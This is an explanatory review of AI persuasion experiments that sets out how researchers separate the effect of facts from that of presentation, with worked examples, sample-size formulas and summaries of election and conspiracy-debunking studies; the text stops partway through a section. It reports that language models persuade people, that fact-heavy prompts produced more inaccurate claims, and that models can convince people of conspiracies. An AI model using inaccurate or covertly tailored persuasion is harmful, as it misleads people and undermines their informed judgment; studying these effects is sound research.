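# Separating Information from Persuasive Technique in AI Persuasion Experiments

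## What it means to separate information from technique

AI persuasion experiments measure how much a conversation with a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, changes what a person thinks. Most of them concern politics. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues (2025) had more than 2,300 Americans chat with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 US presidential election. The conversations raised support for the favoured candidate by about 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Political advertising shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), though a point of vote choice is not the same as a point on a support scale.

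A result like this doesn't show which part of the conversation persuaded people. A chatbot that argues for a policy offers facts and reasons, and it may present them politely, confidently, as a story, or in a way tailored to the reader. One well-run experiment can measure the total effect, but separating the effect of the facts from the effect of their presentation is much harder because every message contains both.

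### A typical experiment

The largest study of this kind, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), covers three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants came from Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in research. Each passed a short writing test, gave some demographic details and received one issue at random. They rated their agreement with three statements about it from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing.

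A computer then randomly assigned them to a treatment group or a control group. People in the treatment group talked with a model instructed to persuade them to adopt a particular stance. They could stop after two turns and still be paid, or continue for up to ten. On average, they talked for seven turns and nine minutes. The control group had no persuasive conversation, though in many experiments the control group also talks with an AI, about something neutral. Afterwards, everyone rated the same statements again.

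The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average attitudes after the conversation, in percentage points (pp). If both groups start at 50, and the treatment group ends at 60 and the control group at 52, the effect is 8 pp. The treatment group is compared with the control group rather than with its own starting score because people's second answers drift even when nobody has argued with them. They reconsider, misremember their first answer, or guess what the researcher hopes to see. In the average condition that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, the effect was 9.4 pp.

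The same random assignment can also determine what kind of persuader a participant encounters. In this study, it determined which model was used, whether the model received data about the participant, and which of eight strategy prompts, or instructions about how to persuade, the model was given. The basic prompt told the model simply to be as persuasive as possible. The information prompt told it to concentrate on facts and evidence. The other six named other approaches, such as storytelling.

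### Content and technique

Informational content means the facts, evidence and arguments that a message offers for its conclusion. This is close to what Coppock (2022), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, calls persuasive information, which includes claims about why a policy is needed, what it would do and what it would cost. The content need not be true. Researchers usually measure it by counting fact-checkable claims, which are statements that someone could test against evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues use the term "information density" for the number of such claims the AI makes in a conversation.

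A persuasive technique is a way of presenting a case that could in principle be used with different facts. Moral reframing, for example, ties a policy to values the listener already holds. In deep canvassing, the persuader draws out the listener's views before arguing. Communication researchers often divide a message more finely, into content, structure and style, as *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) does. In this report, structure and style both count as technique.

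An invented argument for night buses shows what it would take to vary one part and leave the other alone.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | The council should run buses all night. A trial last winter carried 1,100 passengers a night. A third of them were hospital or warehouse staff. It cost £400,000, and drink-driving arrests fell by 12 percent. |
| Same facts, different style | At three in the morning a nurse leaves the ward and finds no bus. Last winter she had one, and shared it with 1,100 passengers a night, a third of them hospital or warehouse staff. The trial cost £400,000. Drink-driving arrests fell by 12 percent. The council should give her bus back. |
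| Same style, fewer facts | The council should run buses all night. A trial last winter carried 1,100 passengers a night. The service was useful, and the town would be better off with it. |
| Both changed | At three in the morning a nurse leaves the ward and finds no bus. Last winter she had one, and shared it with 1,100 passengers a night. Now she walks home in the rain. The council should give her bus back. |

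If one randomly assigned group reads the original and another reads the story with the same facts, any difference in their attitudes comes from the style. Comparing the original with the shorter plain version shows how much the missing facts affected attitudes. Comparing only the original with the last version, which differs in both style and facts, shows which is more persuasive but not why.

Comparisons between strategy prompts mostly don't separate information from technique, because both can change at once. Under the information prompt, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made more than 25 fact-checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts. The experiment did not hold the tone or length of its replies constant.

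Even in theory, the separation is imperfect. The nurse is there for style, but she is also a small piece of evidence about who needs the bus, and a fact-checker would have to decide whether her empty bus stop counts as a claim. Appeals to what other people think are harder to classify. One of the eight strategies told the model to show that others, especially people like the listener, agree with the stance. Coppock distinguishes persuasive information from group cues, which are messages about which groups support which position, and would class much of this strategy as a group cue, while acknowledging that real messages often mix the two. Yet "six in ten nurses want night buses" is a checkable statement, and a researcher counting claims would count it.

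### Three questions about one experiment

An experiment can measure the effect of telling a model to use facts, the effect of the facts themselves, or the share of the conversation's total effect that passes through those facts. These are different quantities, and an experiment that measures one well may measure the others badly.

The effect of the instruction is the easiest to establish. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the information prompt beat the basic prompt by 2.29 pp (95% CI 1.84 to 2.75), with total effects of 10.60 pp and 8.34 pp respectively. The computer chose the prompt at random, so the difference can be attributed to the prompt. But the basic prompt is not a fact-free baseline, because a model given it still uses plenty of facts, even if it doesn't concentrate on them. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), an audit of models in simulated everyday conversations, reports that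 asking models to be persuasive makes them rely more on the information-based techniques they already use most.

To find the effect of the facts, a researcher would have to add or remove claims and leave everything else unchanged, as in the bus example. Hackenburg and colleagues took a less direct approach. They calculated the average number of claims and the average attitude afterwards for each prompt, then fitted a line through the results. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 pp more persuasion. At that rate, the information prompt's 2.29 pp advantage would correspond to seven or eight extra claims. This doesn't show that the claims caused the advantage, because a prompt that produces more claims may also produce longer replies or a more expert tone.

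The share of the effect that passes through facts is another separate quantity, and the nearest available figures do not measure it directly. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that information density explains 44% of the variability in persuasive effects across all their conditions, and 75% among models that commercial developers had trained for conversation. Those percentages concern why some conditions persuaded more than others, not how much of the attitude change in a given conversation came from facts. If every chatbot gained 6 pp just by being attentive, and facts added between 0 and 6 pp on top, facts would explain all the variation between chatbots but well under half of the typical effect.

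Reports easily move from one of these to the next. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in *Science*, moves within a few lines from the success of the information prompt to the 0.3 points per claim, and then to information density as the main single mechanism behind differences in persuasion. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that people find chatbots that give facts more persuasive than ones that tell good stories. This fairly describes the effect of the prompts, but a reader will naturally take it to describe the effect of the facts themselves.

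A diagram with three boxes separates the questions. The left box is the treatment, here the prompt. The middle box is the mediator, a variable on the causal path between treatment and outcome, here the number of claims. The right box is the outcome, the person's attitude. One arrow runs from the prompt to the claims, and another from the claims to the attitude. A third runs directly from the prompt to the attitude and represents the effect of everything else the prompt changes. The effect of the instruction is the sum of all the routes from prompt to attitude. The effect of the facts is the single arrow from claims to attitude. The share is the part of the total effect that passes through the claims. Methodologists call this part the indirect effect and calculate it with formulas that require further assumptions.

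The assumptions are needed because causes that nobody has measured can affect both the mediators and the outcome. In a 2019 draft of the same book, Coppock adds a box for these causes to a version of this diagram that has several possible mediators, each marked with a question mark. Coppock wrote of what happens between exposure to information and a change of attitude, "I know whether, but I don't know how." Curiosity would be one unmeasured cause in the UK experiments, where participants chose how long to talk. A curious person stays longer and so hears more claims, and may also be readier to change their mind whatever the claims are. Random assignment ensures that curiosity has no influence on which prompt a person gets, but curiosity can still influence how many claims they hear.

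### Two older ideas behind the experiments

Psychologists have long asked whether a message changes minds through its substance or through other features, such as who delivers it. By the 1970s they had many conflicting results. The same feature, even one as simple as an expert source, increased persuasion in one study, had no effect in another and reduced it in a third. Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, explained these conflicts by proposing two routes to persuasion. On the central route, a person thinks carefully about the merits of the case, like a citizen who responds to a Treasury plan for tax reform by going to the library, consulting tax attorneys and recalculating their own taxes under the new rules. On the peripheral route, a simple cue changes the person's attitude without that scrutiny, as when a citizen backs the plan because the official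 proposing it seems credible. Which route dominates depends on how motivated and able the person is to think about the issue. According to the model, attitude changes made by the central route last longer, better resist counterarguments and better predict behaviour.

As Petty and Briñol (2008) explain in *Psychological Processes Underlying Persuasion*, any feature of a message or its source can persuade through either the central or the peripheral route, so the model's two routes do not correspond to facts and technique. An attractive face is usually a peripheral cue, but in an advertisement for a beauty product it can serve as evidence that the product works. Conversely, the mere number of arguments may sway a reader who is not thinking hard. Content and technique are properties of the message, whereas the routes describe what the recipient does with it. An experiment that raises the number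 of claims and finds more persuasion has therefore not shown that anyone weighed them. The usual test is to vary the quality of the arguments. If weak ones persuade as well as strong ones, people were probably not reading closely. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) disputed the division into two routes, arguing that a single process covers both.

Coppock's book addresses a different dispute, over whether people respond to unwelcome evidence at all. Coppock argues that people from opposing groups move in the direction of the information by a small and roughly similar amount, so their views stay about as far apart as before. Theories of motivated reasoning hold instead that people interpret new information to fit the conclusion they already favour, so evidence against their view can even strengthen it. Coppock argues that this backlash is rare to nonexistent.

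One of the experiments behind this claim used a newspaper article of about 1,000 words in which Senator Rand Paul called for a 14.5% flat tax. On a seven-point scale, reading it raised support by 1.13 points among Republicans and 0.54 among Democrats in an online sample, and by 0.52 and 0.29 among policy professionals. All four estimates are in the same direction, which counts against backlash. The results fit the claim of similar amounts less well, since Republicans moved about twice as far as Democrats in both samples. The smallest estimate has a standard error of 0.20, so it is hard to distinguish from zero.

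Coppock's view suggests that, in AI experiments, a persuader who supplies reasons should have some success with almost anybody, and that tailoring the message to the listener's politics may add little. Hackenburg and colleagues cite Coppock's book when they describe persuasion by information. But the book's evidence does not show that information persuades more than technique. Paul's article also called the tax authority a "rogue agency" and identified its author as a Republican. Coppock argues that most of the article's effect came from the information, but this is a judgment about the text, because the experiment compared the whole article with no article.

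The 2019 draft has an imaginary case that shows why the parts need separating. A progressive listens to an uncle's Thanksgiving speech in favour of a border wall. On scales up to 100, support for the wall falls from 2 to 1, support for other border security rises from 20 to 25, and liking for the uncle falls from 90 to 8. In Coppock's reading, the arguments persuaded the listener a little, but the wall's association with people the listener despises lowered support for the wall itself. Asking the listener whether the conversation was convincing would have measured mostly anger.

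### Informing and manipulating

People judge influence partly by its means. A doctor who changes a patient's mind by citing trial results informs the patient, but using flattery to promote the same advice would be closer to manipulation. If most of an AI's effect comes from the facts and arguments it offers, the case for calling it informative is stronger, because people could in principle check what moved them. They would find it much harder to check the effect of a message that the AI had tailored to their age, party and worries without telling them.

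Persuasive information can itself be misleading. Across the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, an automated fact-checker rated 81% of the claims as accurate. The information prompt, which told the model to use facts, led the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to make more claims, and a larger share of them were inaccurate. Only 62% were rated accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. Coppock expects false information to persuade just as other information does. A one-sided choice of true facts can also leave a person worse informed. Technique is not always suspect, since deep canvassing is largely listening and a story can be both moving and true.

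Whether a chatbot manipulates people also depends partly on consent. Participants in the election experiments of Lin and colleagues knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), but voters outside such experiments may not know this. Measuring how much of the effect comes from content and how much from technique does not settle whether a given chatbot is manipulative, but it can help in choosing safeguards against one that might be. Checking claims for accuracy addresses persuasion through facts, and limiting the use of personal data addresses persuasion through tailoring.

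## Planning the arms and the sample size

To find out what facts and technique each contribute, a researcher can remove one of them from a persuasive chatbot, compare several strategy prompts, or vary facts and technique independently. These designs use different sets of experimental groups, or arms, and suit different questions. Some need far more participants than others.

### Subtraction, head-to-head and factorial designs

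A subtraction design compares a chatbot that already persuades people with versions that each lack one feature. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) used this design in an eight-arm experiment with a chatbot that argues people out of conspiracy theories. If removing a feature shrinks the effect, that feature contributed to it, but if the effect stays the same, the chatbot didn't need the feature, at least while it had the others.

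A prompt meant to remove one feature of a message usually changes others too. In one arm, Costello and colleagues told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning. They point out that this also removed citations and precision, and in the transcripts the model told more stories. The weaker effect in that arm therefore reflects both the loss of facts and the increase in storytelling.

In a head-to-head design, every treated participant talks to a persuasive chatbot, and only the strategy prompt differs. This produces a ranking of prompts, which may be all that a campaign needs, but it treats the strategies as alternatives and does not vary them independently. In the 707-issue study by Hackenburg and colleagues, no arm paired storytelling with the number of claims that the information prompt produces. One prompt described all the strategies and let the model choose how to combine them,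 so the mixture was not randomly assigned.

A factorial design randomizes each ingredient separately, so every combination occurs. Statisticians first developed these designs for agricultural experiments, as *Causal inference from 2^k factorial designs using the potential outcomes model* (2012) notes.

### A two-by-two example

Suppose a researcher crosses the number of claims (few or many) with the delivery (plain, or full of stories and appeals to the listener's values). A computer assigns each participant to one of the four resulting chatbots or to a control group. These invented results are persuasive effects in percentage points.

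| | Few claims | Many claims | Effect of many claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain delivery | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Technique-heavy delivery | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Effect of technique | 4 | 0 | |

The main effect of claims is the average of 5 and 1, or 3 pp. The main effect of technique is the average of 4 and 0, or 2 pp. The interaction is the difference between the two effects of claims, 1 − 5 = −4 pp, which means that extra claims add 4 pp less when the delivery already uses a lot of technique.

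A subtraction design would miss this. Removing the claims from the chatbot with many claims and heavy technique lowers the effect by 1 pp, and removing the technique doesn't change it. The researcher might conclude that neither matters much, yet removing both would lower the effect by 5 pp. A researcher who instead started from the plain chatbot with few claims and added each ingredient separately would find gains of 5 and 4 pp, and might expect 13 pp from the combination when the true figure is 9. Each design leaves out one cell of the table, and the researcher needs all four to calculate the interaction.

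The effect of one ingredient can also depend on another. If technique helped only in a message full of facts, adding either one alone to the plain chatbot would achieve nothing, and removing either one from the full chatbot would eliminate the whole gain. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary features in combination, and they suggest factorial experiments on the amount, selection, sourcing and framing of evidence.

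Even with all four cells, the regression output is easy to misread. If the analyst codes each ingredient as 0 or 1 and includes the interaction, the coefficient for claims is 5 pp, which is the effect under plain delivery only. Coding them as −0.5 and +0.5 gives the average effect, 3 pp. Some analysts drop the interaction altogether. Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich (2025), in *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments*, found that 19 of 27 factorial experiments in top economics journals were analyzed without it. Dropping the interaction increases statistical power if it is zero but can give wrong answers if it isn't. In this example, the analyst would report that claims add 3 pp, which is too low for a plain chatbot and too high for one that uses a lot of technique.

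Hackenburg and colleagues ran a full two-by-two experiment, though it tested training methods. Using two open-source Llama models, they crossed fine-tuning on about 9,000 successful conversations with a reward model. The reward model scored at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and the system sent the most promising one. On average, the reward model added 2.32 percentage points and fine-tuning added 0.26. Neither the fine-tuning effect nor the interaction (p = 0.558) was statistically significant. The nonsignificant interaction is weak evidence that the two methods work independently, because interactions are much harder to estimate than main effects.

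### How many people

For a comparison of two equal arms, the number of people needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here δ is the true difference between the arms, and σ is the residual standard deviation, the spread in final attitudes that the analysis leaves unexplained. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 comes from 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The sample sizes below are illustrative and assume that σ is 20 points.

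| True difference | A comparison with a difference of about this size | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 9.4 pp | Average AI conversation against control | 70 |
| 2.3 pp | Information prompt against basic prompt | 1,200 |
| 0.43 pp | Personalization against none | 34,000 |

Halving the difference you want to detect quadruples the sample you need, because the formula squares the difference. A few hundred people are enough to show that a chatbot persuades, but far too few to show whether its information or its technique is responsible.

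Much of the spread in final attitudes exists before the conversation begins. Someone who starts at 15 on a policy will probably finish well below someone who starts at 85, whichever chatbot they use. Researchers therefore measure attitudes beforehand and include them in the regression, which removes the spread that initial attitudes predict. The remaining standard deviation is the original one multiplied by √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between attitudes before and after. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment on disclosing persuasive intent, the standard deviation after the conversation was 27.08 on a 0–100 scale. A correlation of 0.67 would reduce that to 20, and the sample needed to detect a 2.3 pp difference would fall from about 2,200 people per arm to 1,200.

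A residual standard deviation of 20 points is, if anything, a slightly cautious assumption. If the 91,000 conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' study were spread evenly over the eight prompts, their confidence interval for the information prompt's advantage implies a standard deviation of 17 or 18 points.

In a two-by-two with N people in total, the standard error is 2σ/√N for a main effect and 4σ/√N for the interaction. The interaction's standard error is twice as large because the interaction combines four averages, each from a quarter of the sample, while a main effect compares two halves of the sample. With σ at 20, detecting the 3 pp main effect of claims in the example would take about 1,400 people in total, and detecting the −4 pp interaction would take about 3,100. That interaction is unusually large. Detecting one half the size of the main effect, or 1.5 pp, would take about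 22,300 people.

That is 16 times as many as for the main effect, a ratio Gelman (2023) derives in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. Gelman assumes that the interaction is half as large as the main effect. If the two are equal in size, the ratio is 4. Under his assumption, an experiment with 80% power for the main effect has only 10% power for the interaction, and statistically significant estimates of the interaction average more than three times its true value. A large interaction estimate from a small experiment is therefore probably exaggerated, even when the interaction is real.

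To show an interaction, researchers have to test the difference between the two effects, and some skip this test without noticing. In the example, the effect of claims might be significant under plain delivery (5 pp) but not under technique-heavy delivery (1 pp). According to Data Colada, a blog on research methods, people often conclude from this pattern that an interaction has "worked", but two effects can fall on either side of the significance threshold without differing significantly from each other.

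When several arms share a comparison group, it makes sense to enlarge that group. The second experiment in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) had chatbots ask people to sign real petitions. It was planned with 1,000 people for each of eight strategies and 2,000 for the control group. The larger control group makes comparisons between a strategy and the control more precise, but not comparisons between strategies. On a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 20, comparing two arms of 1,000 people could reliably detect only differences of about 2.5 points or more.

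Sample size also limits what can be concluded from a null result. In the conspiracy experiment, the full chatbot reduced belief by 10.9 points, but the experiment had 80% power only for differences of at least 6 to 7 points between the full chatbot and its variants. Removing a feature that contributed 3 points would usually not have produced a statistically significant difference.

### What to compare the chatbot with

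Researchers use several kinds of comparison group.

| Comparison group | What the information prompt's effect then includes |
|---|---|
| No conversation | Facts, technique, time spent thinking about the issue, and the experience of talking with an AI |
| Neutral conversation | Facts, technique and time spent thinking about the issue |
| Basic prompt | Only what the information prompt changes in an already persuasive chatbot |

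Leaving out a control group is risky, especially when researchers have selected people for their strong views. Costello and colleagues kept only participants who rated their conspiracy theory at 50 or higher out of 100. Some of those people will have given an unusually high answer the first time and a more typical one the second, which is called regression to the mean. In a second experiment, the researchers included a control group that chatted with an AI about firefighters, the American medical system, or cats and dogs. They used three neutral topics so that the result would not depend on the quirks of one. Belief fell by 1.4 points in that group and by 14.6 among people who discussed their theory.

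The measured effect of a conversation can depend on the comparison group. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), a debunking dialogue about the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump reduced belief by 6.95 points relative to an irrelevant dialogue, but by 5.60 relative to a static list of information. For theories about the killing of Charlie Kirk, the figures were 7.48 and 6.48. The smaller numbers don't isolate the effect of technique, because a dialogue, unlike a fixed list, can supply facts that answer a person's particular reasons for believing the theory.

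The difference between two persuasive arms in percentage points doesn't depend on the control group, but one arm's percentage advantage over the other does. The information prompt's total effect is 27% larger than the basic prompt's. If a different control group lowered both totals by 2 pp, the difference between the prompts would stay the same, but the advantage would rise to 36%.

Comparison arms may also contain the element being tested. In the voice conversations of *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), the model used evidence in 73% of conversations when it had no stance to argue, compared with 88% when it argued one side of the issue and 98% when it argued the other. A researcher who assumed the conversations without a stance contained no facts would underestimate the effect of facts. Researchers can easily find this overlap by coding the transcripts of every arm, including the controls.

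### Many issues, many models and a plan

In an experiment on a single issue, the measured effect of a technique can partly reflect the material available for it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that persuaders' use of content strategies varied strongly between items, while their use of social strategies barely varied. An information prompt might do well on a topic with plenty of striking statistics and badly on one without them.

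Randomizing people across many issues averages over such differences. It also lets researchers check whether one issue is producing the result, by repeating the analysis without each issue in turn. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues let people raise money for a cause by clicking a screen up to 100 times. Those who had talked with a persuasive AI clicked 2.3 more times on average, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers excluded a petition on child poverty. The choice of issues also matters. For the first set of issues in the 707-issue study, the researchers picked policies with moderate public support, because people who already rate a policy at 95 have almost no room to move up.

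Results from one model may not carry over to another. In the 707-issue study, the information prompt had a significantly larger advantage with GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o than with the August 2024 version. Randomizing the model within a study is better than comparing separate studies, which differ in many ways at once. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found large differences between studies but included too few studies to establish reliably which features were responsible.

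With many issues, models, prompts and outcomes, some comparison will look impressive by chance. Preregistration, which means filing the hypotheses and analyses before collecting data, lets readers see which comparisons the researchers planned. Without it, one warning sign is an effect that appears in only one subgroup, with a p-value just under 0.05 and no earlier reason to expect it. Exploration is still useful if researchers then test what they find on a new sample. In the petition study's first experiment, effects on attitudes did not correlate with effects on behaviour. The researchers preregistered that analysis for the second experiment and found the same. In the conspiracy study, all the analyses of what the AI said were post hoc, so they deserve less weight than the comparisons between arms.

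### When people drop out

Random assignment makes the arms comparable at the start, but the analysis covers only participants who finish. If long, fact-heavy replies drive away the people who disagree most, the information prompt will look more persuasive than it is. Signs of this problem include differences between arms in completion rates and in the prior attitudes of those who finish.

In the second experiment of Costello and colleagues, 5.08% of people dropped out of the full dialogue, 2.40% out of the control conversation, and 0.82% out of an arm that received a single message. When the researchers repeated the analysis assuming that no one who left had changed their mind, the effect of the dialogue relative to control fell only from about 13.1 points to 12.5. This check is conservative unless the people who left had moved in the opposite direction.

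Lee bounds are a stricter method. The analyst removes participants from the arm with less dropout until both arms have kept the same share, taking out the highest scorers in one calculation and the lowest in a separate one. The two results give a range for the effect. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used this method in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* because dropout differed between arms in two of their four experiments. The AI's advantage over human persuaders stayed positive across the whole range.

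Uneven dropout between arms is a bigger problem when the effect being measured is small. If one arm loses 4% more of its participants than another, and those people would have scored 25 pp lower than the ones who stayed, the arm's average will be 1 pp too high. That error is minor for a persuasive effect of 9 pp but more than twice the estimated effect of personalization.

### Checking that the prompt did its job

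A manipulation check tests whether a treatment changed what the researcher meant it to change. Language models don't always follow instructions closely. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked models to write messages as short as those of human debaters, some regularly exceeded the target length and others fell short. The researchers had to adjust the requested length each day to bring the average closer to the target.

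The most direct way to check whether an instruction worked is to code the transcripts. In the first conspiracy experiment, the chatbots made 0.7 specific empirical claims per conversation in the arm told to avoid evidence and about 13 in the other arms, so the instruction had clearly worked. A good check also covers what should have stayed the same. In another arm, where the researchers told the model to inform people and not to persuade them, its use of facts and evidence barely changed, but its rapport-building fell by 1.42 standard deviations.

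In the two-by-two design, the number of claims should differ between the few-claims and many-claims arms but be the same for both styles of delivery. Suppose the many-claims chatbot makes 25 claims in plain delivery but only 15 when it also tells stories. The estimated effect of technique would then include the effect of losing 10 claims. If each claim really added 0.30 pp, the slope in the 707-issue study, that estimate would be 3 pp too low.

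Researchers can also ask participants what they experienced. In the petition study, people rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they had felt each psychological mechanism that the prompts targeted, such as anticipated regret. For each prompt, the targeted mechanism was generally rated highest. Such ratings are less reliable than transcripts, because someone who has just changed their mind may rate everything about the conversation more highly. Hackenburg and colleagues raise this possibility in their comparison of AI and human fundraisers, because people rated the AI higher on every mechanism.

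If a check fails, the safer course is to analyse all participants in the arms they were assigned to, and to fix the prompt before the next experiment. Dropping the conversations in which the model strayed from its prompt could remove different kinds of people from different arms, because a model may stray more often with talkative or hostile participants.

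## Taking the facts away

The most direct way to find out whether a chatbot needs facts to persuade people is to tell it not to use them. Researchers have tried this in conversations about conspiracy theories and election candidates. The chatbots persuaded people less in both, though the instruction probably removed other things along with the facts.

### Debunking conspiracy theories

This work began with *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, explained what convinced them of it, and rated their belief from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the theory with GPT-4 Turbo for three rounds, while a control group talked with it about something unrelated. The debunking conversations lowered belief by about 20%, for example from 80 to 64.

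*Science*, which published the paper, later issued an expression of concern while it evaluated problems with the data. According to Phelan's summary, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently, and an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset. They posted corrected data in September 2026. The two experiments now have 748 and 1,346 participants, of whom 2,044 rated their belief both before and after the conversation. The reduction in belief is still about 20%. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

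Many psychologists had thought that people believe conspiracy theories because the theories meet a psychological need, and would therefore resist counterevidence. Costello, Pennycook and Rand suggested instead that earlier corrections had failed because the evidence wasn't compelling enough or didn't address what the particular person believed. Their 2024 experiments couldn't test that explanation directly because they compared a whole debunking conversation with an unrelated one. Besides evidence, the debunking conversation included patience, courtesy and a partner who took the theory seriously.

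*Just the Facts*, the eight-arm experiment by Costello and colleagues, took the conversation apart. It had 1,297 participants and used GPT-4. The arms included these changes:

| Change to the conversation | What the change tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Participants were told that the AI aimed to change their minds | Whether the AI has to hide its purpose | Belief still fell |
| Participants had to debate the AI | Whether the conversation has to be cooperative | Belief still fell |
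| The AI gave facts without otherwise trying to persuade | Whether the AI needs persuasive technique | Belief still fell |
| The AI kept its explanations concise | Whether the AI needs long replies | Belief still fell |
| The AI tried to persuade without counterevidence | Whether the AI needs facts | No detectable effect |

The most informative comparison is between the arm that presented facts with no other attempt at persuasion and the arm that tried to persuade without counterevidence. The facts-only arm still weakened conspiracy beliefs with most of the rapport-building removed, but the arm without counterevidence did not. This suggests that an attentive conversation with a capable AI is not enough on its own to weaken a conspiracy belief.

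The evidence that technique is unnecessary is weaker than the evidence that facts matter. With about 160 people per arm, the experiment could easily detect the loss of the full chatbot's 10.9-point effect, but it could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 6 points. Even if the facts-only arm had done exactly as well as the full chatbot, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would have been about ±4.5 points. The abstract calls the debunking effect robust across most manipulations, but the results rule out only large contributions from the other features, not moderate ones.

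Costello and colleagues also coded which tactics the model used in each conversation, and only reasoning-based tactics significantly mediated the change in belief. This result may largely repeat the comparison between arms rather than add separate evidence, because much of the variation in the use of evidence came from the instruction to avoid it. Participants who felt persuaded overwhelmingly credited the AI's rational, evidence-focused approach. Their explanations fit the other results, but people often don't know what changed their minds, and it is more flattering to have been persuaded by evidence than by friendliness.

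### Election conversations without facts

Beliefs about conspiracies are partly beliefs about facts, so it isn't surprising that facts can change them. Preferences between politicians also depend on values and party loyalty. Lin and colleagues tested whether facts affect those preferences too.

Besides the US presidential experiment, the researchers ran one with 501 people on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics, and later added experiments on the 2025 Canadian federal election and the 2025 Polish presidential election. Each election experiment randomly assigned participants to an AI that argued for one of two leading candidates. The Canadian and Polish experiments also varied the AI's instructions, and both included an arm in which the model was told to persuade without facts or evidence.

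The researchers added those arms because a peer reviewer objected to their original analysis. The first version of the paper relied on scoring the AI's behavior in the US conversations on 27 persuasion strategies. Politeness, fact-based arguments and replies to the person's own concerns were associated with larger changes in preference. The referee, whose report appears in the journal's peer review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, objected that observing "the AI used X strategy" is only correlational. A participant's curiosity, for example, could explain both why the AI used facts and why the participant was persuaded. The referee asked for an experiment that randomized the strategies.

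Lin and colleagues ran what they called "knock-out" experiments, in which they prohibited the AI from using one strategy and measured how much less persuasive it became. Removing facts significantly reduced the effect on candidate preference in both Canada and Poland. They concluded that facts and evidence are a key part of why the AI persuades people, even those who initially oppose its candidate.

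Results for stated vote choice were less consistent. In Canada, the AI arguing for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, increased the share of people who would vote for him by 7.20 percentage points when it used facts and by 2.46 when it avoided them, a statistically significant drop of about two thirds. The difference was not significant for his opponent, Mark Carney, or for either of the Polish candidates. Someone can move 15 points towards a candidate without changing their vote, so these null results don't contradict the findings on preference. But the two-thirds figure describes only one candidate in one country, and shouldn't be treated as the typical effect of removing facts.

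Removing facts did not reduce the AI's effect on turnout more than other changes did. Among supporters of the Polish candidate Rafał Trzaskowski, the AI with the full instructions raised the stated likelihood of voting by 4.40 points compared with the AI that argued for his opponent. Removing facts reduced that effect by 3.55 points, not quite a significant change (p = 0.072). Prohibiting personalization reduced it by 5.20 points, and removing the detailed instructions on how to persuade reduced it by 5.98. Facts may matter more for deciding which candidate is better than for deciding whether to vote, although the sample was small enough that these differences could be noise.

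The facts that persuaded people were not always accurate. In Canada, as in the United States, the AI arguing for the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate statements. In Canada that candidate was Poilievre, and removing facts made the clearest difference to votes in his case. A model can also use facts and arguments to promote false conclusions, as *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) illustrates.

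In their signed review of the paper, Vargiu and Nai raised a different doubt about the coding of strategies. The prompt told the model to be respectful and fact-based and to use analogies and metaphors, so finding that it was polite and factual might show only that it follows instructions. They also noted that the list of strategies mixed content with form, since a model can make the same counterargument politely or rudely. In response, Lin and colleagues cited an arm of the Polish experiment that gave the model no advice on how to persuade. This version was not significantly less persuasive than the full one (a difference of 1.82 points, 95% CI −2.68 to 6.31), and it used largely the same strategies, apart from telling fewer stories. The model therefore seems to use facts by default.

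The baseline effects in Canada and Poland were two to three times as large as in the United States. Lin and colleagues suggest that Americans had already heard so much about Donald Trump, and to a lesser extent Kamala Harris, that further facts had less effect. One would expect this if new information drives persuasion. However, the elections also differed in party systems and voter polarization, and nobody randomized how much participants already knew. A direct test would compare familiar facts with unfamiliar ones on the same issue.

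### The same conversation from a different messenger

An AI may also persuade people because it is not a person. It has no obvious party or social background, and admitting doubt to it may be less embarrassing than admitting doubt to another person. If so, the facts might persuade people only because an AI presents them.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested this by telling half of their 955 participants that they were talking with an AI and half that they were talking with an expert. All of them talked with GPT-4o, about either a conspiracy theory or another belief that experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. The researchers also varied whether the model wrote in a human-like tone.

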